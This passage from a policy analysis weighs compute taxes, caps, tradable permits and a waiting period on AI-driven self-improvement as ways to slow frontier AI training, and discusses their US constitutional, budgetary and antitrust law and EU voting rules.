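Another difficulty is that x measures computing, while the harm comes from what models can do, so better algorithms make a cap outdated just as they do a tax threshold. Harm also depends on progress from earlier years, because a dangerous method doesn't disappear at the end of the year. Economists often treat this kind of build-up as a reason to prefer a tax for carbon dioxide, since one year's emissions barely change the total in the air. One year of frontier training can change the state of the art a great deal, so the same conclusion doesn't easily carry over to AI.

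Nobody has measured b or h for frontier training, so we can't use the formula to choose between a tax and a cap. Both complications about value favour a cap, even if harm rises slowly.

### Controlling the amount or the cost

A tax stops the least valuable work and lets the most valuable continue, an advantage that Weitzman's example leaves out because its developers are identical. Officials who set a separate cap for each developer have to guess who needs the computing most. Suppose that, after x units, another unit is worth 110 − 2x million dollars to one developer and 90 − 2x million to a second. With a cap of 10 units each, the last unit is worth $90 million to the first developer and only $70 million to the second. A tax of $80 million per unit leads the first to use 15 units and the second to use 5. Together they still use 20 units, but the computing is worth $50 million more to them.

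The argument for a cap is that it gives a government direct control. If a government wants no training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, Calero writes, it can forbid such runs, while a tax can only discourage them. A tax rate that is too low changes little, and one that is too high stops so much training that the tax loses its advantages over a cap. Calero adds that caps may be easier to monitor because they refer to physical quantities. That advantage is small here, since a levy on research compute needs almost the same records.

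A cap can also be too strict or too loose. If it is too strict, it could cripple the industry, because developers cannot pay to exceed it. If it is too loose, it has no effect until developers reach it. In the first example, developers would use 50 units without a tax or cap, so a cap of 60 would change nothing.

A fixed tax also weakens over time. If better algorithms raise the value of each unit by $10 million a year, a tax of $80 million per unit allows 10 units in the first year, 15 in the second and 20 in the third. To keep developers at 10, the government would have to raise the tax to $90 million and then $100 million. A fixed cap would keep the limit at 10, but developers would have a growing incentive to exceed it.

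### The overhang, and whether a brake beats a pause

That pressure is the overhang, the unused progress in chips and algorithms that developers can exploit all at once when a restriction ends. A large overhang also makes the restriction harder to enforce while it lasts. The forbidden level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, so more countries and small companies can do so, and a developer that breaks the rules gets a bigger jump in capability. If the overhang grows large enough, the government has to either ease the restriction or start limiting chip production and research, which Calero expects to be very costly.

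Calero argues against short pauses because he wants a slowdown to lengthen what he calls a critical window, the range of capability in which preparation does the most good. In this window, safety researchers can experiment on models that are close enough to the dangerous ones to be informative but not yet dangerous in the same way. The best-known pause proposal, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked developers to wait six months before training anything more capable than GPT-4. Calero objects that this pause would have come long before the window, when extra time was of little use.

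A simple invented model can test the claim. Capability normally rises one step a month, and the critical window runs from step 24 to step 36. During a restriction, chips and algorithms keep advancing at their usual pace. Afterwards, capability rises two steps a month until it catches up.

| Restriction | Time in the critical window | Largest overhang |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | none |
| Six-month pause from month 15 | 10.5 months | 6 months of progress |
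| Six-month pause from month 24 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Six-month pause from month 30 | 15 months | 6 months |
| Half speed for six months from month 24 | 12 months | 3 months |
| Half speed for two years from month 24 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Two-year pause from month 24 | 30 months | 24 months |

The pause that ends just before the window makes matters worse, as Calero says it can, because developers are still catching up when they enter the window. But a six-month brake does no better than a six-month pause that starts at the same time. The two-year brake gains a year mainly because it lasts until capability has passed through the window, and a two-year pause gains more.

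The gradual brake makes better use of the time. During the two-year pause, researchers can study only models at the bottom of the window, and afterwards developers rush through the rest of it in six months. The brake gives researchers steadily more capable models to study and leaves half the overhang. A long brake therefore beats a short pause, mostly because it lasts longer, though its gradualness also helps if people learn more from stronger models.

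The result also depends on how fast the overhang grows. If none built up, a six-month pause inside the window would add the full six months, but a pause before the window would still add nothing. Calero thinks a restriction lasting several years would slow the overhang's growth, because chip makers that sell fewer chips learn less about making them. Limits on research compute would slow it too, since they also hold back new algorithms.

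Calero would still accept a pause if harm jumps sharply with capability, if no warning signs show where the danger lies, if preparation gets little easier as the danger approaches, or if preparation takes so long that only a full stop allows enough time. Several of these conditions are plausible for loss of control. He also warns that a long stay in the window is risky because it gives thieves more time to steal a model and gives more developers time to catch up.

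In his second essay on pacing, Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also sees a pause as a blunder if development later resumes from a worse position. But he expects politicians to use a blunt measure, such as shutting down a laboratory, if nobody has a better one ready.

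Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) uses "overhang" in almost the opposite sense, to mean problems that have built up for the leading developers because their models improve so quickly. Slowing down would shrink these overhangs, so Thompson suspects that pacing is commercially useful to the companies that call for it, even if their concern about safety is sincere.

### The 15 percent cap

Dean and Larsen propose the most specific quantity limit of late 2026, which would cap capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

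A rough check suggests that a one-year delay is plausible. In the plan's example disclosure, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute, so the cap would cut the compute for that research by a factor of 4.4. Gan assumes that a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace, in which case the cut would reduce the pace of research by a little more than half. The check also assumes that each developer's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world. The cap would then delay the explosion by about 11 months if it would otherwise come two years after the cap starts, or by about eight months if it would otherwise come after one year.

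On these assumptions, the delay cannot exceed about 15 months, however late the explosion would have come, because the cap is a share of the developer's compute. As the developer buys more chips, that 15 percent share grows, and after 15 months it equals the amount of compute the developer used for research before the cap. A yearly limit in FLOP, like Calero's, would not grow automatically, but officials would have to decide how much growth to allow.

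The check leaves out AI's contribution to its own development, which is Dean and Larsen's main concern. It also depends heavily on how research progress changes with compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so developers that give up a large share of their compute lose less ground than one might expect.

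Setting a tax to achieve the same cut would be hard because the required rate depends on what computing costs developers. In the simple contest from the earlier section, reducing research by a factor of 4.4 takes a rate of 340 percent if each dollar of computing costs a developer $1. If it instead costs the developer $3 in lost sales to customers, the required rate is 1,020 percent. Officials who assumed a cost of $1 when it was really $3 would charge 340 percent and cut research by about half instead of by three quarters. They could correct the rate later, but a cap would achieve the intended cut from the start.

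Under the cap, chips move to other uses rather than sitting idle. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research to 20 percent of its compute. The share for serving customers rises from about a fifth to about half, and the shares for misuse monitoring and other research each rise from 4 to 11 percent. Customers would get more computing and probably lower prices. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested a similar shift for Meta. He describes limits on inputs as easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game. The levy has the same weakness, since both depend on an honest count of research compute.

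### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes limiting time instead of computing. He treats recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as a range of activities. The range runs from tasks that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code that filters data, to a model that builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any person intervening or understanding what happens. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of the latter and wants the law to keep companies away from it.

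Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) sets this period at perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

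Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer control the result, the waits would total 84 days. Over the same six generations, the proposed legal wait would total 12 to 18 months.

Both totals are upper limits, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that all progress stops during the wait. In practice, researchers would keep using the previous model. Suppose that model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it two and a half times as fast. A 75-day wait then delays progress by 15 days, and a 14-day wait by less than three. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the 75-day wait delays progress by 60 days. The speed limit therefore has little effect while each new model speeds up research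 modestly, but a strong effect if AI suddenly becomes much better at research, which makes it a sensible design for a risk that arrives suddenly.

It restrains the use of new models but not the amount of computing, so a developer could still use more chips for research done by people and older models. A levy would instead charge for all research compute, whether people or models direct the work. The two could operate together. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that, under the voluntary version, no outsider can check the 14 days and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt.

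Amodei has moved away from limits on compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in September Amodei had suggested either limiting compute for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a certain capability without matching safety and security. He now prefers to block such models, because that rewards a company for making its models safer, while a limit on compute only slows it down. The same criticism applies to a flat levy. Charging developers a lower rate once regulators have approved their safety measures would address most of this criticism, but officials would then have to judge safety as well as count FLOP.

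Parekh also describes an essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published hours later. They call for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and would raise them only as developers prove their safeguards work. They don't specify a waiting period, a role for government or a means of enforcement.

### Trading permits

A cap can have one of the main advantages of a tax if companies may trade their permits. Suppose the two developers that value computing differently each have permits for 10 units. The first would buy five units from the second at $80 million per unit, leaving them with 15 and 5, the same division as under the tax. Several governments use this system, called cap-and-trade, to limit carbon emissions. If the government auctions the permits instead of giving them away, it also raises revenue.

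Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose such a system in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, but for serving customers rather than for training. They fear that a general cap on computing for development would be harsh and would damage advanced research. Their aims are to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Each company receives free allowances of electric power according to this rule:

A = O × B × C

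- O is the company's output, measured as the FLOP it uses to serve customers.
- B is a benchmark for the power that an efficient company needs per FLOP.
- C is an adjustment that the government can raise, for instance to reward clean energy, or lower as a penalty.

If a company's output is 100 and both B and C are 1, it receives 100 allowances. An efficient company that needs only 0.8 of an allowance per unit has 20 left to sell, while one that needs 1.25 has to buy 25 more. Companies can also save unused allowances for later years.

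To predict the result, Bornstein and Bedi assume that a company's losses from poor performance are 1/xᵏ when it uses x FLOP, and that each FLOP costs a. Without the system, the company minimises its total cost by using:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If it can buy or sell allowances at a price of b per FLOP, it uses:

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, use falls from 10 to about 7.1. The allowance price acts exactly like a tax of b, because a company that uses another FLOP gives up an allowance it could have sold. The number of free allowances affects only the company's profit. In this example, the company is better off than before if it receives free allowances for at least about 8.3 FLOP.

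Bornstein and Bedi say they prove that the system reduces computing, but their proof takes the price of allowances as given. If identical companies each used 10 units of computing and had allowances for 10, all of them would want to sell and none would need to buy. The price would fall to zero, and each would go on using 10. The system reduces computing only if allowances are scarce overall, which is doubtful under their rule because a company that serves more customers eventually receives more allowances. The rule limits the power used per FLOP, much as Sweden's refunded charge rewards plants for polluting less per unit of energy, but the total can still grow. The simulations plot the same formulas and use no data on how real companies behave.

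A cap-and-trade system for research compute would need a fixed total. Calero objects that trading could increase the danger even if total compute stayed the same, because start-ups could sell their permits to the leader, and a FLOP used for research is more dangerous at a frontier developer than at a start-up. Carbon trading doesn't have this problem because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Saving permits creates a similar problem, since a developer could store several years' worth and use them on one enormous run.

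A single-rate tax has the same fault, because it lets the leading company buy as much compute as it likes. A graduated levy works better because it charges the largest users a higher rate. A permit market could achieve a similar effect by requiring two permits for each FLOP above a threshold, or by limiting how many permits a company may hold, but either rule would give up some of the gains from trade.

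### Permits with a price ceiling

In 1976, the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a scheme that combines a tax with a cap. The government issues a fixed number of permits, sells more at a high set price to anyone who needs them, and pays a lower set price for unused permits. The number of permits determines the outcome in ordinary conditions, and the two prices determine it if the officials' estimate turns out to be badly wrong.

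In the example where harm rises quickly, the government could issue permits for 10 units, sell extra ones at $87.5 million per unit and buy back unused ones at $72.5 million. Developers would buy permits until they use 11.25 units if computing is unusually valuable, and sell them back until they use 8.75 if it is worth less than expected. These are the best amounts, which neither the tax nor the cap achieved. The mixture reaches them exactly only because the example has two possible outcomes, but with more outcomes a well-designed mixture should still do at least as well as a tax or a cap alone.

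The price ceiling is a weakness if a catastrophe may lie just above the cap, because a rich enough developer can always pay to go further. Calero's plan reverses the order, so developers pay a rising tax until they reach a limit they cannot pay to exceed. This suits a harm that grows gradually up to some level and may jump beyond it. Another possible mixture is a deposit, which Bornstein and Bedi suggest a developer could pay before release and get back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. This would put a price on harm that occurs, so officials would not have to estimate the danger of each FLOP. It could not deter a harm much larger than the deposit, or one that left nobody able to enforce the forfeiture.

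## Finding a lawful route for a tax, a cap or an agreement between companies

The US Congress can almost certainly tax frontier training and can probably cap it. Developers that agreed on a tax or a cap among themselves would risk prosecution. A tax would be easier to pass in the Senate than a cap, but both would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### When a tax becomes a penalty

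The Constitution gives Congress the power to "lay and collect Taxes", and Congress may use a tax to discourage an activity as well as to raise money. A levy on research compute would most likely count as an excise, which only has to apply the same rules in every state. A yearly charge for owning AI chips is riskier because the Supreme Court has classed taxes on personal property as direct taxes, which Congress has to divide among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the population would owe a tenth of the money even if it had hardly any chips, so chip owners there would pay very high rates.

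Courts can also reject a charge because it is really a punishment. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), a company that had employed one boy under 14 received a bill for $6,312.79, a tenth of its profits for the year. The Supreme Court struck down the child labour tax as a penalty. An employer owed the same tenth whether it had hired one child or hundreds, it owed nothing unless it knew the child was underage, and Labor Department inspectors helped enforce the tax.

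The Court reached the opposite result in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), ruling five to four that a charge on people who did not buy health insurance was a valid tax. Congress had called the charge a penalty, but Chief Justice John Roberts judged it by how it worked. Officials expected about four million people a year to pay it rather than buy insurance, and those who paid had broken no law.

| | Child labour charge (struck down) | Insurance charge (upheld) | Levy with a 200% top rate |
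|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tenth of profits for any violation | Never more than the price of insurance | Up to $2 on each extra dollar of research |
| Depends on guilty knowledge | Yes | No | No |
| Who enforces it | Tax and labour officials | Tax officials | Tax officials, if Congress chooses |

The levy's size is its main legal weakness, because Roberts did not say how large a charge can be before it becomes a penalty. The 200 percent rate is the highest in the hypothetical schedule from the section on rates.

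Older cases suggest that a high rate does not by itself make a tax invalid. In 1950 the Supreme Court upheld a tax of $100 an ounce on marijuana sold to unregistered buyers, writing that a tax can be valid even if it "definitely deters" the activity. In 1994 it treated a Montana drug tax of about eight times the drug's value as a punishment, mainly because only people arrested for a crime had to pay it. The Court wrote that neither a high rate nor an obvious intent to deter is enough by itself to make a tax a punishment.

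A 200 percent rate would therefore probably survive a legal challenge if training above the threshold stayed legal, the tax office collected the levy and it raised substantial revenue. The repeat surcharge in the same schedule is more vulnerable, because spending one dollar over the threshold could add $7 billion to the next year's bill, much as employing one boy cost the furniture company a tenth of its profits. The smoother version avoids this by taxing only the smaller of the two years' excesses.

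A ruling that the training levy is a penalty rather than a tax would also matter less today than the same ruling did for the child labour tax in 1922. At that time the Court did not let Congress regulate child labour directly, so only the taxing power could support the tax. The Court has since read Congress's power over commerce much more broadly, and a court could still uphold the levy under that power.

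Developers would have a reason to rush their training while Congress debated a levy, which Congress could prevent by backdating it. In 1994 the Supreme Court allowed an amendment to an existing tax to reach back about 14 months, but in 1928 it refused to let Congress backdate a new gift tax by five months. A training levy would be a new tax, so backdating it even briefly carries some legal risk.

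### Passing a tax with a simple majority

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills about taxes, spending and the national debt, limits debate to 20 hours, so a simple majority is enough. Faivre and Cen count this as a significant advantage of AI taxes over other kinds of AI regulation. It works in four steps:

1. Both chambers adopt a budget resolution that tells their committees how much to change revenue or spending. The president does not sign it.
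2. The tax committees write the levy, and the House passes it first, because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start there.
3. Any senator can challenge a provision under the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd. The Senate's parliamentarian, a neutral adviser on procedure, judges whether it complies. If it doesn't, keeping it takes 60 votes.
4. Both chambers pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it.

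The Byrd rule excludes provisions that do not change revenue or spending, and provisions whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other policy. A levy that officials expect to raise billions of dollars would probably pass this test. The methane charge that Congress adopted through reconciliation in 2022 is a good precedent. Oil and gas companies were to pay $900 for each ton they released above a threshold, rising to $1,500 after two years.

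Rules that accompany a tax often have to be dropped from a reconciliation bill. In 2017 Republicans used reconciliation to cut the health insurance charge to zero, but they left the legal duty to buy insurance in place. In 2025 they cut a $200 tax on gun silencers to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian would not let them remove the registration requirement. By the same logic, a reconciliation bill could probably contain the training levy and the records needed to calculate it. A limit on the size of single runs, a duty to publish compute figures or a system for approving safety cases would probably have to be dropped.

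The Byrd rule also makes an extremely high rate risky, because a levy officially estimated to raise no revenue would fail it. In the earlier example of a developer without rivals, a rate of 150 percent stopped all taxed training and raised nothing. Reconciliation therefore suits a levy that slows training but leaves some of it to tax.

A tax that passes narrowly can also be undone quickly. In early 2025, after winning Congress and the presidency, Republicans cancelled the regulation for collecting the methane charge before any company had paid. They later postponed the charge itself until 2034. Developers that expected the same to happen to a training levy might delay some research instead of giving it up.

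### The votes after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, gives them at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats. From January they could pass a levy through reconciliation without Republican votes, if nearly all Democrats agreed.

President Trump could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. According to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, the new majorities are expected to gain leverage in negotiations over government funding, and a levy could conceivably be part of a funding deal. But none of the Democratic tax bills of 2026 described earlier taxed training,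 and Parekh reports only that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation.

Trump is open to at least one tax on AI companies. He has said that he wants to stop American companies from building data centres abroad, or charge them a "tremendous tax" if they do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. Such a tax would not affect training in the United States, and he said his aim was to keep computing out of Chinese hands. A training levy looks unlikely before his term ends in January 2029 unless another serious incident changes his mind.

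### How far an agency may set the rate

The first rates would probably be wrong, so someone must be able to change them without a new act of Congress. In the closest precedent, telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue to support service in poor and rural areas, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates that percentage every quarter. Opponents argued that the payments are taxes and that Congress must therefore set a maximum amount or a fixed rate.

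The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" by making clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority, and the test is no stricter for taxes. The law required the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" to support its programmes. According to FindLaw's summary of the ruling, that word means the FCC must raise as much as the programmes need and no more.

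A levy that pays for AI inspectors would fit this precedent easily, because the cost of the inspection programme would limit how much the agency could collect. A levy designed to slow training has no comparable limit, so it fits less well. If Congress told an agency to set whatever rate was sufficient to make AI safe, a court could reasonably ask what the maximum rate was.

Congress could, for example, set the top rate at 200 percent and name a goal, such as holding the growth of taxed research compute to 50 percent a year. The law could then let the agency raise or lower the rate by up to half to meet that goal, so the top rate stays between 100 and 300 percent. In 1928 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement in *J. W. Hampton v. United States*. The law in that case let the president raise or lower a tariff by up to half to make up for differences between American and foreign production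 costs.

Without such a law, neither the president nor an agency could create the levy. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on tariffs that Trump had imposed under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. The Court held on 20 February that the law's power to "regulate" imports does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight" (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026).

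The reasoning applies well beyond tariffs. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* notes that the Court treated a tariff as a tax, and that the framers gave the executive branch no taxing power. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* reads the decision to mean that a power to regulate does not necessarily include a power to tax. If Congress created an AI agency and told it only to regulate dangerous training, the agency could not charge for that training without legal risk. Congress would have to write the levy explicitly into the law.

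### Capping training under the commerce power

A cap would rest on Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states. The most useful precedent is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had permission to plant 11.1 acres of wheat but planted 23, and argued that the extra grain was for his own farm. The Supreme Court upheld his penalty because many farmers doing the same would together affect the national price. A developer that trained a model for its own research and never sold it could expect a court to reject the same argument.

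The Court has since limited this power. In the health insurance case, five justices concluded that Congress cannot use it to make people buy something. But a cap would only restrict companies that already train models, so this limit should not apply.

A plain cap would be hard to get through the Senate. It raises no revenue, so it cannot go through reconciliation and needs 60 votes to end debate. With 54 seats, Democrats would need six Republican votes, and the bill would then need the president's signature.

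Auctioning permits might get around the 60-vote requirement. In 1993 Congress used a reconciliation bill to let the FCC auction radio frequencies, and the auctions raised a great deal of money. Capping research compute and auctioning the permits would also raise money. Opponents would argue that the revenue was incidental to the limit, and there is no ruling on such a cap.

A cap also needs clearly defined terms. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress capped "research compute" without defining it, a developer could ask a court to rule that reinforcement learning does not count. Congress could define the term itself or expressly leave the definition to the agency. New agency rules often take a year or more and then face lawsuits, so a formula in the law would adjust the cap faster as chips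 get cheaper.

A president has little power to impose a cap alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump cancelled the order in 2025. A duty to report is much weaker than a limit, and no one has tested whether the act would support a limit.

### Challenges over speech and property

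Developers could argue that the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of expression. Appeals courts have treated computer code as speech while allowing the government to regulate what the code does. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training counts as speech. If training does count, a limit in FLOP has the advantage of applying regardless of what the model would output. Courts generally uphold such limits if they serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and do not restrict much more speech than necessary.

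A licence is more open to a free-speech challenge than a cap. Under Amodei's five principles, the government could block a training run if a model was too capable for its safeguards, which Parekh calls close to a licence to train. Judges are especially suspicious of rules that require speakers to get permission in advance, because officials can use them against ideas they dislike. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would help defend a licence in court, as would strict deadlines and quick appeals.

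A levy raises its own free-speech problem. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the owner of the *Minneapolis Star* paid about two thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in 1983 because it singled out the press, and a few large newspapers within it. The training levy would also tax an input, exempt small users and fall on a handful of companies, with OpenAI paying nearly all of it under the invented schedule.

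Supporters can answer that a model developer is not a newspaper. In 1991 the Court also let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers, because the difference in treatment did not threaten to suppress particular ideas. These arguments would probably succeed, but they are untested. A law that set out the evidence of danger from large-scale training would be easier to defend than one that simply taxed the biggest developers.

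Property claims look weaker. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a regulation that goes too far can count as a taking. Judges weigh how much value the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. A developer under a cap keeps its chips and can use them to serve customers, so it would lose little while demand for computing stays high. Ordinary taxes do not count as takings.

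Compulsory disclosure is the exception, because the government can owe compensation if it reveals trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. The US Supreme Court held this in a 1984 case about the pesticide maker Monsanto. A levy law could avoid most of this risk by requiring that the detailed research logs go to an auditor and that only totals be published.

### An agreement among developers

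Suppose four developers sign a contract that requires each to pay 50 cents into a common fund for every dollar it spends on training above $60 billion. The contract could take effect within weeks, without a vote by any legislature. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it face fines of up to $100 million, executives face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

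The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge agreements between companies in two ways. They condemn price fixing and plain limits on output without examining the effects. For restrictions that form part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow development could count as a limit on output, and a safety motive would then be unlikely to make it lawful. The firm says a court would look much more favorably on an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

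The contract above makes additional training more expensive for every member, which has much the same effect as fixing the amount of training directly. The US Supreme Court ruled against a similar arrangement in 1899. In that case, six makers of iron pipe had paid agreed sums per ton into a pool and shared out the money, as part of a scheme to keep prices up.

The hardest precedent for developers is a 1978 Supreme Court case against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, warns that this case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

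Holland & Knight conclude that the existing safe harbours, laws that shield some kinds of cooperation, offer only partial protection. The main one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture, and limits damages to the actual loss if the venture notifies the government. The Act could cover a shared safety laboratory but not a training levy, because it generally does not cover agreements that restrict what members research on their own.

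The Defense Production Act may also protect companies from antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. The government set up such an agreement in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has tried this for an AI slowdown, and officials would first have to find a threat to national defence.

#### What officials have offered

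AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who meant that rules plus an exemption would protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

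Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, although many wanted official guidance. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticizes the Biden administration for withdrawing the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

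Agency guidance would help companies share reports of dangerous behaviour or test models together, but it could do little for a levy. As Mondaq notes, guidance controls only how the agencies use their own discretion, and private plaintiffs may still sue. Informal approval gives no immunity either. In a 1940 case, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that officials had known about and approved their price-fixing.

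On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over their leaders' statements six days earlier in support of pacing. The subscribers claim that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of paid subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). A signed levy contract would immediately prove an agreement, for which public support is only weak evidence.

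Developers may, however, jointly ask Congress for a levy. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against lorry companies, the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying even when its purpose is to hurt competitors. Four developers can therefore lawfully propose to Congress a charge that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

### Why sports leagues can do it

Baseball's luxury tax is also a charge that competitors agreed to impose on one another. It is exempt from antitrust law because the teams negotiated it with the players' union. Labour law encourages employers and unions to bargain over pay, and bargaining would be pointless if antitrust law then made the result illegal. Courts have therefore exempted the rules that employers and unions agree on.

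The exemption is fairly wide. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), American football team owners had failed to reach a deal with the players' union and imposed a fixed wage of $1,000 a week on reserve players. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption still protected the owners, because the wage grew out of the bargaining process. The exemption does not apply where workers have no union, as in American college sport. In 2021 the Court ruled unanimously against the sport's governing body, which had limited the education benefits that colleges could offer their athletes.

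AI developers could not easily copy the leagues. Even if their engineers formed a union and signed a contract limiting training, the limit would mainly affect customers and rival companies, not wages or hours. In 1975 the Court refused to exempt a deal between a union and a building company that shut other firms out of work. Regulators cannot extend the exemption to cover such a contract either because, according to Mondaq, an agency can interpret an exemption but cannot create one.

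### The cartel charge

Some critics think pacing would be a cartel even if it were legal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that it would let today's leaders cut their enormous training bills without fear of being overtaken by more ambitious competitors, and that new rules would burden small companies. The article compares pacing to a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. That plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, which let industries write their own codes until the Supreme Court struck down the law authorizing it in 1935.

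The simple contest from the earlier section supports part of this charge. A levy that held all four developers at the threshold raised their profits and gave the public nothing, and a cap with free permits would do the same. But a tax on all their spending left profits unchanged and gave the public the money the developers saved on training. So the charge is strongest against a private agreement or a cap with free permits, and weakest against a tax that collects a lot of money.

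A statutory levy also partly addresses the complaint about small companies, because it exempts them. But a newcomer trying to catch the leaders would eventually have to cross the threshold, and would then pay the levy on the kind of research that the leaders had done before it existed.

The subscribers who sued oppose a private agreement but accept that AI should slow down for safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They call the agreement a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility. In response to calls for a waiver, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies need not wait for one before they start work on safety. One of the Chamber's experts opposes an exemption and prefers rules that apply before development, arguing that the major developers have shown they lack the right incentives. If that expert is right,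 the antitrust objection to an agreement is a reason to pass a law.

### Voting rules in the European Union

In the European Union, the choice between a tax and a cap largely decides how many governments must agree. All 27 have to approve a tax measure, so any one can block it. Rules on the internal market need the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65 percent of the population, and a majority in the European Parliament. The EU passed its AI Act under the treaty article on the internal market, which expressly excludes taxes.

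EU taxes need the approval of every member state, and this rule has stopped several of them. In 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies, but a few governments, including Ireland and Sweden, blocked it. Nine or more countries may go ahead without the rest, but eleven tried this in 2013 with a tax on financial trades and never put it into force. A single country can also tax training within its own borders.

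Climate policy followed a similar course. The Commission proposed a carbon tax in 1992 but could not get every government to agree. In 2003 the EU created its carbon trading system, which caps emissions, by majority vote. The system raises a great deal of money from auctions, but the EU's highest court decided in a 2011 case that it is not a tax, partly because the market sets the price. The EU could try the same route for tradable permits for research compute, but carbon trading rests on its environmental powers, so permits for AI would need a different legal basis.

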